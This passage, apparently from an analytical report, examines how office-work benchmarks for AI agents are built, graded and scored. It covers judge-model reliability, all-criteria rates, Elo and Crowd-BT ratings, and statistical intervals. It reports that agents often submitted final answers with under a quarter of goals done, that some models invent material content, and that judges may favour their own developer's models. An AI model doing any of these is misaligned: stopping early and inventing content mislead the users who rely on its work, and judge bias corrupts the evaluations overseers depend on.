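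The paper treats this drop as a sign that agents have trouble adapting to changes. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the second day's work may be harder, and any mistakes from the first day carry over. It would be fairer to compare these agents with another group that does the same second-day work but has all the changes in place from day one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 6.5 percentage points on the first day to 4.0 on the third. If each day's work depended entirely on the previous day's, the gap would tend to grow. The days evidently aren't that tightly linked, perhaps because each one brings some new work that an agent can do even after an earlier mistake.

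### Learning from earlier assignments

Keeping a history can also help an agent learn about the job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests for this kind of improvement with 120 "ladders" designed by more than 50 experts. Each ladder has five assignments for the same professional role. Later assignments build on earlier ones through shared data, reusable tools and skills, strategies that worked, the user's preferences or the rules of the profession.

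An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. The parameters the model learned in training stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent learns has to be stored in the memories, skills and other records that its harness keeps between assignments. Changes it makes in the 19 simulated applications also carry over to later levels of the same ladder.

The researchers compared two settings across 17 combinations of model and harness. In one, the agent could submit its work for each level only once. In the other, an agent that failed received feedback based on the rubric and could revise its work once. Allowing a revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The increase doesn't measure learning alone, since a second attempt can succeed by luck, and each extra pass gives the agent access to another level.

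With feedback and revision, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 286 of the 600 levels (47.7%) and completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Levels that stayed locked count as failures in these percentages. Each of the other 92 ladders ended at one failed level, so the system attempted 378 levels and passed about 76% of them.

If the system had a constant 76% chance of passing any level it reached, it would pass about 47% of all levels and complete 25% of the ladders. The actual result is close to this, so there is no obvious sign that the system got better or worse as it climbed. But later levels may be harder, which could hide real learning, and the ladders on which an agent reaches those levels may be the easier ones. To measure how much experience helped, researchers would have to compare the agent with a copy that had the necessary files but lost its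 memories and skills after every level.

*No Reset* (2026) objects more broadly that benchmarks designed to reward memory can't show whether an agent's history helps or hurts on ordinary tasks that don't require it. The paper instead evaluates agents that keep their history across a series of independent tasks. The objection seems to apply to *Continual Learning Exam*, whose experts deliberately gave the agent something to remember. It also means that AA-Briefcase scores might not rise if agents could keep their notes from week to week, because old notes can contain mistakes or outdated rules as well as answers to later questions.

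### Making the same kind of work longer

The projects and workdays above differ in subject and difficulty as well as length, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of length. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to make business tasks at five sizes in seven fields, including finance, logistics and manufacturing.

The generator assembles tasks from modules. A module is a piece of business work with required inputs, expected outputs and conditions for completion. To lengthen a task, the generator adds modules and connects them to the existing work. It can make a later step depend on an earlier output, require several results to be right together, or reuse an early result much later. Some tasks also include changes that force the agent to revise work it has already done.

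A rule-based program then solves each task, which proves that a solution exists. Liu and colleagues measure the size of the task by adding up the tokens in that program's tool calls and the responses to them:

L = Σ [tokens(call) + tokens(response)].

The five sizes range from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, with 210 tasks at each size. These numbers aren't comparable with the token counts for AA-Briefcase, which cover only what the model writes. Longer tasks also allow more tool calls. The limit is the number of calls the solving program made, plus half the number it needed for business operations.

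Five models attempted all 1,050 tasks. On average, they completed 90.4% of individual business goals at the smallest task size and 46.8% at the largest. Every model also completed a smaller share of whole tasks at the largest size. The largest tasks are about 16 times the size of the smallest, so under a simple version of the product rule, the success rate on a large task would be the rate on a small one raised to the sixteenth power.

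| Model | Tasks completed at 64,000 tokens | Product-rule prediction for 1 million | Tasks completed at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 1.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | less than 0.1% | 1.9% |

All five models did better than the prediction. One reason is that the averages combine very different fields. At the largest size, no model completed any task in research or manufacturing, while Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek each completed more than half of the tasks in documentation and social-media campaigns. Sixteen times as many tokens also don't necessarily create sixteen times as many chances to make a fatal error.

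The models' ranking also changes with task size. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed more of the smallest tasks than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but less than a third as many of the largest. A ranking from short, separate runs may therefore be a poor guide to which model would do best on a continuous project.

The decline in the share of individual goals completed is harder to explain by accumulated errors alone. If the goals were independent and length only gave agents more chances to fail, agents would still complete about 90% of the goals at every size. Dependencies account for part of the decline, because one failed step can block others, but agents also stopped early. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs at the smallest size and 54.0% at the largest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half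 its tool allowance left.

Agents also became worse at repairing their failures as tasks got larger. When a goal failed a check, they fixed it within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% of the time on the largest. A benchmark that gives every model a correct base-case file for the next week can't detect this kind of decline from week to week, because models don't carry their own mistakes forward.

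Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The generator adds dependencies as it adds work, so the longest tasks also have the most dependencies. When an agent's history reaches about 200,000 tokens, the harness replaces part of it with a summary, so agents probably relied on summaries in the longest tasks but not in the shortest. The experiment also didn't test any Claude models, which hold the top six places on Artificial Analysis's current AA-Briefcase leaderboard. The strongest agents for office work may therefore decline less than the tested agents as tasks get longer.

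### What each design can show about sustained work

The main difference between these benchmarks is what an agent carries from one part of the work to the next.

| Benchmark | What carries forward | What the results can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Standard files, for some later tasks | How well a model produces single deliverables within a large project | Whether it can remember and repair its own work across weeks |
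| HandsOffBench | The agent's own decisions, values and files | Whether agents do worse on a subtask within a project | How much of the drop comes from inherited mistakes |
| ORGWorld | Everything within one workday | How often a model gets through a day of linked duties | Whether it could continue the next day, or work with real colleagues |
| ClawMark | The agent's own work over two to six days | Whether agents keep up with an office that changes | How much of the second-day drop the changes cause |
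| Continual Learning Exam | Memories, skills and application data | How far agents get through linked assignments | How much their experience helped |
| SkillHorizon | Business data and earlier outputs | How success changes as linked work grows | The effect of length apart from dependencies |

None of these designs requires an agent to work for real weeks, and none combines AA-Briefcase's large, messy collections of source files with a history of the agent's own deliverables. But AA-Briefcase already has most of what researchers would need to do this. They could run each later task twice, once with the base-case file and once with the model's own file from the earlier week, and score both with the same rubric. The difference in scores would measure how much the model's earlier mistakes hurt its later office work. A further run that added the model's own notes would show whether memory helped.

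Grading would be the difficult part, because a model's forecast might differ from the base case and still be defensible. A presentation that followed correctly from that forecast would then fail any rubric check that required the base-case number.

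## How deliverables are graded

Designers of office benchmarks grade work in three ways: a program inspects files or the state of a system, a judge model applies a rubric one check at a time, or a judge picks the better of two deliverables. AA-Briefcase combines rubric checks with pairwise comparisons. The same deliverable can do well under one method and badly under another.

### Checks by program

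Programs are best at grading tasks that change something a computer can read back. In AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, agents work in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and other business applications. Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from it. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the applications against two kinds of conditions. Objectives are conditions the agent has to make true, and guardrails are conditions that are true at the start and have to stay true. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it met.

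Programmatic checks take few resources to run and produce the same result every time, and an agent's confident summary doesn't affect that result. They cover only what the designer could specify in advance, so a program can check whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right total, but not whether a memo explains that total well enough for a board member to act on it.

Grading programs can also reject good work over a small detail. Artificial Analysis runs Harvey LAB-AA, its own version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. In Harvey LAB-AA, the agent must save each deliverable under the exact filename in the instructions. A file with a slightly different name counts as missing, however good its contents.

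One way to limit this problem is to let a program change a judge model's fail to a pass, but not the reverse. AA-AnalystAgent, another of the company's benchmarks, consists of numerical questions about spreadsheets and documents. A judge model grades every answer, and a program then passes any answer that clearly equals the reference value. All other answers keep the judge's grade, including correct ones in an unusual format.

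### Rubric checks by a judge model

A rubric check in AA-Briefcase works as follows:

1. The agent submits its files.
2. The grading software sends a judge model the task instructions, one rubric check and the contents of the submission.
3. The judge returns a pass or a fail, with short reasons that cite evidence from the submission.
4. The software repeats this for every check in the rubric.

The judge never receives the project's source files. Artificial Analysis instructs it to consider whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a deliverable just because it can't open the cited source. Withholding the files keeps the job manageable, because a task can draw on hundreds of them and the check usually contains the right answer. In the egg-market task, for example, the judge doesn't need to read any Slack messages to fail an overview that gives Aurora Eggs 15%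 of the market. But a plausible citation to a document that doesn't exist could pass, and an invented figure that no check mentions would probably go unnoticed.

The judge's instructions also rule out partial credit, probably because judges agree more easily on a yes or a no than on whether an answer deserves 60% or 70%. A single check can contain several conditions. One check in the egg-market task sets six conditions for how the overview labels the different ways of housing hens, and an overview that meets only five of them fails the check. The rubric pass rate can therefore understate how much of the required content a deliverable contains.

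Three models serve as rubric judges: Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at high reasoning. The software divides the checks evenly among them, and a single judge grades each check for every model being tested. If Gemini grades a check unusually strictly, it is equally strict with all the models, so the ranking should change little. But if it misinterprets the check, the other two judges can't outvote it.

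*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to judge healthcare and finance work. The agent opens the submitted files and recalculates values instead of trusting a formula. This should catch more spreadsheet errors than reading alone, but the judge can take at least 40 minutes over each attempt.

### Pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparison suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts unlabelled deliverables from models and from professionals in the same occupation, and asked the experts to rank them by how well they fulfilled the request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

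Judge models make grading much faster. Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which software takes two models' submissions for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. A judge model receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission responds better. Documents are supplied to the judge as text and as images.

AA-Briefcase compares deliverables separately on analytical quality and presentation. For the egg-market overview, the analytical comparison depends partly on how many distinct sources support the figures, and faults such as overlapping shapes count against a deliverable in the presentation comparison. As with the rubric, a single judge decides each comparison, and it can declare a tie. The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol on a medium setting, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on high settings, which are newer models than those used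 for the rubric checks.

Comparing two deliverables shows which is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If two agents build board presentations on the same outdated forecast, one can still clearly win the comparison, and only AA-Briefcase's rubric can show that both are wrong.

### How 56% of checks becomes 3% of tasks

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a rubric pass rate of 56% for the same model. Both figures are accurate, and together they suggest an agent that does more than half of what its manager wants but almost never finishes a job properly.

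The product rule, with checks in place of steps, explains most of the difference. The public egg-market task has 11 binary checks. If they were independent and equally hard, a model with a 56% pass rate would meet them all with a probability of

0.56^11 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.2%. The scored tasks may have more or fewer checks, but 3% is well above what the simple calculation predicts.

One reason is that some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model passes 90% of checks on a tenth of the tasks and 52.2% on the rest. Its average is still 56%, but it now passes every check on about 3.2% of tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. Checks within a task can also depend on the same fact, so an agent may pass or fail them together. For example, an agent that uses an old budget may fail four checks it would have passed with the current one.

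Differences in difficulty within a task have the opposite effect. A model that passes each of ten checks 61.6% of the time and never passes the eleventh also averages 56%, but it can't complete the task. One very hard or faulty check per task would be enough to bring an all-criteria rate to zero. The actual rate is above the prediction, so easy tasks and linked checks evidently have the larger effect here.

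In legal work, too, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passed 93.6% of criteria but completed 14.2% of tasks. For a task with 55 criteria, the median in the current version, the product rule predicts a completion rate of 2.6% (0.936^55).

The choice of summary score also affects how models rank. In the July results for AA-Briefcase, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed 51% of rubric checks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 41.8%. But in the presentation comparisons, where a higher rating means more wins, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1660 and Kimi K3 1471. On analytical quality, Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Fable 5. Someone who already has verified figures and wants good-looking slides could reasonably choose a different model from someone who needs the figures produced.

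### Why all-criteria rates aren't comparable across benchmarks

An all-criteria rate depends heavily on how many criteria a task has. Turning the product rule around gives the pass rate per criterion that would produce a given result:

p = P^(1/n),

where P is the all-criteria rate and n is the number of criteria. The table applies this to the leading result on five benchmarks, each at the time of its first published results.

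| Benchmark and leading model | All-criteria rate | Criteria per task | Implied pass rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | about 4 | 70% |
| AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 | 3% | 11 in the public example | 73% |
| HANDBOOK.md, Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% | 12.7 on average | 92% |
| Harvey LAB-AA, Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 55 (median, current version) | 97% |
| DAYJOB healthcare, Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 47.5 (median) | 97% |

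APEX-Agents and DAYJOB have nearly the same all-criteria rate, but the implied share of criteria that the model failed is almost a third on APEX-Agents and about 3% on DAYJOB. HANDBOOK.md has the highest all-criteria rate in the table, although its implied pass rate per criterion is lower than DAYJOB's.

The implied rates are rough. Where the actual rates are known, they are lower, at 56% for AA-Briefcase and 93.6% for Harvey LAB-AA, because the calculation assumes that criteria are independent and equally hard. Pass rates per criterion are also hard to compare across benchmarks, since one designer may split a requirement into six criteria that another would combine into one. All-criteria rates are useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, or for following one benchmark over time if its tasks and grading stay fixed.

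### When one failed check should sink the work

Harvey counts a task as complete only if the deliverable meets every required criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) argues that legal work demands this standard, and in some cases it clearly does. Suppose an agent reviews 40 of a company's contracts for a buyer and misses that one of them lets the company's biggest customer leave if ownership changes. The agent got the other 39 right, but the buyer could still lose much of what it paid for.

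The same standard makes less sense for minor requirements. One egg-market check prohibits any recommendation to invest and also requires American spelling, so an overview in British spelling would fail it, as would one that advised the buyer to invest. A colleague could fix the spelling in a few minutes, but the recommendation breaks a rule about what the document is for.

A deliverable should probably fail as a whole if a check finds an error that could change a decision and that the reader is unlikely to notice. An outdated market share figure is one example. A missing page number doesn't meet either condition, though a law firm or a regulator might have good reasons to insist on it.

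Lowering the pass mark alone doesn't solve the problem. In DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 24.7% of attempts, missed no more than one in 37.8%, and met at least 90% in 62.4%. But Finley and colleagues weight all criteria equally, and they point out that work with a decisive mistake can pass under a lower threshold. In one of their finance tasks, an agent could find a $25.7 million pricing error in a fund's reports, let the reports go out uncorrected, and still meet 95% of the criteria.

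A percentage threshold also allows more mistakes on longer rubrics. Harvey LAB-AA tasks have between 44 and 90 criteria, so a 95% threshold would allow two misses on the shortest rubric and four on the longest. Artificial Analysis therefore counts misses instead, and reports how often a model misses no criteria, at most one and at most two.

It may be best to separate serious failures from minor ones before anyone runs the test. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, does this by marking some criteria as blocking. An attempt that fails any of these scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the whole rubric. The guardrails in AutomationBench work similarly. Writing a rubric like this for office work would take more expert time, and experts would sometimes disagree about which mistakes are serious. But readers could at least see that disagreement in the rubric,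 whereas a pass mark that treats every criterion alike hides it.

Strict grading also magnifies the effect of grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed just 1% of criteria at random, a perfect deliverable with 55 criteria would pass only 58% of the time, compared with 90% for one with 11 criteria. Faulty criteria have a similar effect. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate run of Harvey's benchmark by another testing company, reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 private tasks. Those 17 were a tiny share of the thousands of criteria in the set, but if each was in a different task, no model could have scored above 86% with them included.

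### How often judge models agree with experts

For GDPval, OpenAI trained an automated grader to make pairwise comparisons as its experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it favored the model's deliverable, 0 if it favored the professional's and 0.5 if it was a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and human experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

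The automated grader agrees with experts almost as often as they agree with each other, but experts don't agree very often. Two graders choosing at random, with no ties, would agree half the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. For strong models, a single comparison by either an expert or the automated grader is therefore weak evidence, so a benchmark needs many comparisons.

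Model judges do better on specific criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, compared three judge models with three experts on 4,052 verdicts about whether a report met a criterion. The models agreed with the experts 84.8% of the time on average, while the experts agreed with one another 81.1%. If experts occasionally make mistakes when tired or rushed, a more consistent grader will agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the models were better graders.

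The three models split on 616 of the items, and the experts also split on 60.2% of those, so many of the disputed criteria were probably unclear or open to more than one reasonable answer. AA-Briefcase's normal grading can't reveal such cases because only one judge grades each check.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well a range of leading models grade the work of research and coding agents against rubrics, and found that "substantial noise remains" in their verdicts. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts improved accuracy, but each extra vote helped less than the last. Grading several criteria at once was cheaper but less accurate.

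*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested statistically whether a judge model could replace a human grader. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions by people but failed it on solutions by language models. This evidence is weak because it relies on a single expert, who wasn't grading blind. But AA-Briefcase grades only work by models, so studies of how well judges grade human work may overstate how well its judges perform.

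A judge model can grade consistently without grading accurately. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same answers five times, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of rubric items. Agreement between different judge models was lower, at 0.75 for one pair and 0.84 for another on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating the grading with the same judge does little to correct a misread criterion, because the judge will usually misread it the same way every time.

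Agreement among different judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judge models agree more with one another but not more with people. Clearer wording may lead all the judges to the same wrong interpretation. Designers therefore need to compare at least a sample of the judges' verdicts with those of experts.

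Rankings seem to depend less on the choice of judge than scores do. *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, ranked 18 models with one judge and then with three others, and the order stayed much the same. A judge that is too strict usually lowers every model's score to a similar degree. AA-Briefcase is therefore stronger evidence that Claude Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 than that Fable 5 did 56% of the work correctly.

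### Self-preference, polish and length

A ranking can still be wrong if judges favour some models over others. The GDPval grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed least with the experts when it graded strong OpenAI models. Strong models are harder to grade in general, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader came closer to human levels of agreement on other companies' models. They connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

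Using judges from several companies reduces this bias but does not remove it. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have about a third of their checks graded by a judge from their own company. If that judge passed them 6 percentage points too often, their overall pass rate would rise by 2 points. Kimi K3 would get no such increase because none of the judges come from its developer. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points in July, so self-preference alone would have to reach 15 points on the Anthropic judge's checks to explain the lead. That seems unlikely, but self-preference could explain a lead of one or two points.

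In Harvey LAB-AA, three models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) each grade every criterion. Artificial Analysis tested this panel for self-preference and found little. Averaging the three verdicts reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes, but costs about three times as much as a single verdict.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model family wrote it. If familiarity matters, even judges from three different companies could share a preference for the kind of prose that language models usually write. Panels are still worth having, because the same summary cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families agreed with human graders more closely than one large judge did.

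Judges can also favour whichever submission comes first. Random labelling, as in the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval, deals with this well because each model comes first about half the time. Hiding a model's identity is harder. Patwardhan and colleagues removed names from the files but did not change the writing style, and they note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

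Polish affects human experts as well as judge models. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work, inspect the layout of its files and avoid excess words, experts preferred its deliverables 5 percentage points more often. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs also disappeared. Some of the gain may have come from more accurate work, but most of the documented changes concerned appearance. A judge model that agrees closely with experts may therefore have the same bias toward attractive documents.

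AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately, so a polished but wrong report can win on presentation and still fail its rubric checks. Artificial Analysis designed the benchmark partly to expose such reports. The separation is probably incomplete, because the judge of analytical quality sees the same charts and headings and may mistake neat formatting for careful analysis. The presentation score is also probably the least reliable of the three, since judges and experts in *BenGER* agreed least about presentation and form.

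Length can distort rubric checks because a longer document is more likely to mention whatever the rubric requires. Artificial Analysis adjusts rubric scores for reply length on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. In office tasks, the request can set a limit. For example, the egg-market overview has to fit on one page no larger than A3, so an agent can't pass more checks by adding an appendix. Criteria that forbid specific errors also help, because an agent that lists every possible answer will probably include a forbidden one.

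### Hallucination gates

A rubric can't cover everything an agent might make up. In Harvey's studies, invented content was one of the main reasons legal professionals preferred one deliverable to another. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA therefore adds a hallucination gate, which gives no credit to a deliverable that contains a serious invention, even if it meets every criterion.

According to Artificial Analysis, the check has two stages. One judge lists statements that appear to contradict the source documents, attribute something to them that isn't there, or make a specific claim about the case with no basis in the record. It quotes the evidence for each. A second judge checks each finding against the same documents and upholds it, dismisses it, or merges it with another. It also decides whether the error is material, meaning that it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Only material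 errors trigger the gate. The second stage matters because one false finding would erase the score for an entire task.

The gate has a large effect on the ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0% of criteria, the highest rate among the top 15 entries, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and had a final score of 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 passed 94.4% of criteria, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and ranked first with a final score of 20.8%.

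Vals AI runs Harvey's private tasks without a gate, and its results fit this explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinates on these tasks, scored 16.3% without the gate and 15.0% with it. Grok 4.7, which had 0.74 material hallucinations per task, scored 18.3% without the gate and 9.4% with it. The gate may not account for the whole difference, because the two companies also use different harnesses and judges, and Vals AI warns against comparing the results directly.

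The hallucination counts may also be biased, because the checker, GPT-6 Sol, is an OpenAI model. Among the top 15 entries, every OpenAI model has at most 0.09 material hallucinations per task, and every other model has at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less, but the checker could also be missing the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing several checkers, but its finding of little self-preference is about the panel that applies the rubric, not the hallucination checker. Publishing the same counts from another company's checker would help settle the question.

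Even a perfect gate of this kind wouldn't guarantee that the legal work is correct, because the check doesn't cover citations to statutes or case law. Adding one to AA-Briefcase would be harder, because the checker would have to search hundreds of files that contradict one another by design. For example, an outdated market share of 15% for Aurora Eggs appears in the project's Slack messages, so a checker that only looked for a source would accept it.

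## How the marks become one score, and how precise it is

AA-Briefcase's main score is an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. It combines the rubric results with the judges' comparisons of analysis and presentation. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781, all at their maximum effort settings.

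### From wins and losses to a rating

The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. If a model leads by d points, its expected win rate is

W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a 30-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leader is expected to win about 54% of comparisons. A 100-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point gap to 91%.

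Software calculates the ratings by finding the numbers that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. These results determine only the gaps between ratings, because adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000. In its version of GDPval, it instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so ratings from the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

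The Elo formula takes every verdict at face value, but judge models make mistakes. Since version 1.1, AA-Briefcase has used Crowd-BT, a method from research on combining the rankings of many workers, some more reliable than others. It adds a number q for the quality of the judge. In the method's standard form, the chance that a judge prefers the first of two submissions is

P = qW + (1 − q)(1 − W).

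The judge reports the true outcome with probability q and the reverse otherwise. This gives the ordinary Elo formula when q is 1 and random verdicts when q is 0.5.

If q is 0.9 and a model wins 80% of its comparisons with another, the ordinary formula puts it 241 points ahead. Crowd-BT makes the lead about 338 points because it treats some of the losses as judging errors. This keeps a strong model's rating from falling far when a judge wrongly prefers a much weaker model's work.

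Artificial Analysis uses past verdicts to estimate judge quality separately for analysis and presentation. This corrects only for random mistakes. If the judges consistently prefer dense slides, their verdicts look reliable, and models that make dense slides get higher ratings.

### Turning rubric results into matches

A rubric produces passes and fails for one submission, not a winner between two. To put these results on the same scale, the software creates synthetic matches, in which the model with the better rubric result under a fixed rule wins. Judge models decide whether a submission passes each check, but no judge picks the winner of a match, so the software doesn't correct these matches for judge quality. Any mistakes in the checks therefore carry into the rating.

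The effect of the conversion depends on what counts as a match, which the published description doesn't define. If each match compares two models' totals for a whole task, a model that passes eight of 11 checks gets the same win against one that passes seven as against one that passes none. If each match compares the models on a single check, the margin matters, because a model that passes many more checks also wins many more matches.

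The software then combines the results for the rubric, analysis and presentation into one rating by maximum likelihood, which again means choosing the numbers that make the observed results most probable.

### What a rating of 1811 means

The rating also feeds into the company's Intelligence Index, an average of nine benchmarks in which AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%. The conversion is

index value = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000),

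where "clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. A rating of 1811 becomes about 0.66. The 30-point gap to Claude Fable 5.2 becomes 0.015, which after weighting is about 0.2 points on an index that runs to 100. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses here when it adds a model, so later matches don't change that model's index score.

A score of 0.66 shows where a model's rating falls between 500 and 2000, the limits the company chose for the scale, not how much of the work the model completed. The rating is relative because it comes from pairwise comparisons, so a model can lead while meeting every criterion on only 3% of tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did at launch. In OpenAI's original GDPval, a 50% win rate means that graders preferred the model's work as often as a professional's, but AA-Briefcase uses another model as its fixed point.

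Ratings from different versions aren't directly comparable either. In July, under version 1, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1574. The 237-point difference between that and the December rating of 1811 includes real improvement, but the scale also changed. In September, the company moved the fixed point and changed how it samples comparisons (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 1.1 then introduced Crowd-BT, which widens the gaps between ratings, as the 80% example shows. The order of the models stayed largely the same.

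Two models' ratings can be compared fairly only if they come from the same leaderboard. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was rated 1653 on the December leaderboard. That is 158 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5, which should therefore beat it about 71% of the time.

### Trade-offs inside the combined rating

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose July results on the rubric and on presentation ran in opposite directions, ended up with similar combined ratings.

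| Measure | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric pass rate | 51% | 41.8% |
| Presentation rating | 1471 | 1660 |
| Combined rating | 1543 | 1501 |

The combined ratings predict that Kimi K3 would beat GPT-5.6 Sol about 56% of the time, but on presentation alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 75% of the time. A single Elo rating for each model can't express both, because Elo places every model on one scale from worse to better.

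The order also depends on how much presentation counts. Suppose the combined rating were a plain average of three ratings, one each for the rubric, analysis and presentation. The July figures would then imply that Kimi K3 is about 158 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the average of rubric and analysis, and 189 behind on presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol would take the lead if presentation counted for more than about 45% of the total instead of a third. This is only a rough guide, because the real combined rating comes from a statistical fit.

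The rating doesn't account for time or cost. Kimi K3 averaged 56 minutes and $10.57 per task, about ten times the cost of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6.

### What a ten-point interval can cover

Artificial Analysis publishes an interval for each rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is rated 1811, with an interval from 9 points below to 10 above, and the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gap between the two models is about 14 points either way. A 30-point gap is then too large to be explained by chance in the comparisons. The 15-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is borderline.

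The score's precision is limited because many of the comparisons are not independent. For a model whose opponents are about as good as it is, a margin of error of ten points requires about 4,600 independent comparisons. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, and each model attempts each task once. The software can compare one submission with those of many other models, but if the agent opened the wrong budget in its only run, the same bad spreadsheet loses to all of them. Those losses are good evidence that the spreadsheet is bad, but much weaker evidence of how often the agent makes that mistake.

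Artificial Analysis calculates intervals for its version of GDPval with a "sandwich estimator", a formula that stays valid when the fitted model is not exactly right. The formula can also account for shared submissions, but only if the analyst specifies which comparisons belong to the same task. Without this grouping, an interval shows how precisely the judges' verdicts determine the ranking of these particular submissions, but not how the ranking might change with other tasks.

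That second uncertainty is probably larger. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons overall, but its win rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if the software measured the win rate on each task perfectly, with only 91 tasks the margin of error would be about 29 rating points either way. The standard deviation of 20 is a guess, but it would have to be as small as 7 for the margin to shrink to ten rating points.

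The tasks also come in four groups. Those within a scenario share files, a field of work and often the same authors, so a model that copes well with the banking files may do well on all the banking tasks. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. AA-Briefcase has about 23 tasks per scenario. Even a slight likeness, with ρ at 0.05, gives a design effect of about 2.1, which means that the 91 tasks carry as much information as 44 unrelated ones. The margin of 29 points would grow to about 41.

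Readers who only want to know which model did best on these 91 tasks can ignore this. But somebody choosing a model for an insurance company wants to know how well it would do on office projects in general, and four projects are a very small sample of those. Four projects are also too few to estimate ρ reliably, so nobody could use them to calculate a trustworthy interval for a model's performance on office projects in general.

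Running every task several times would at least show how much luck affects a single run. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each combination of model, harness and effort setting got three attempts at each task, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of the three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, so in about a quarter of cases the same setup both passed and failed the same task.

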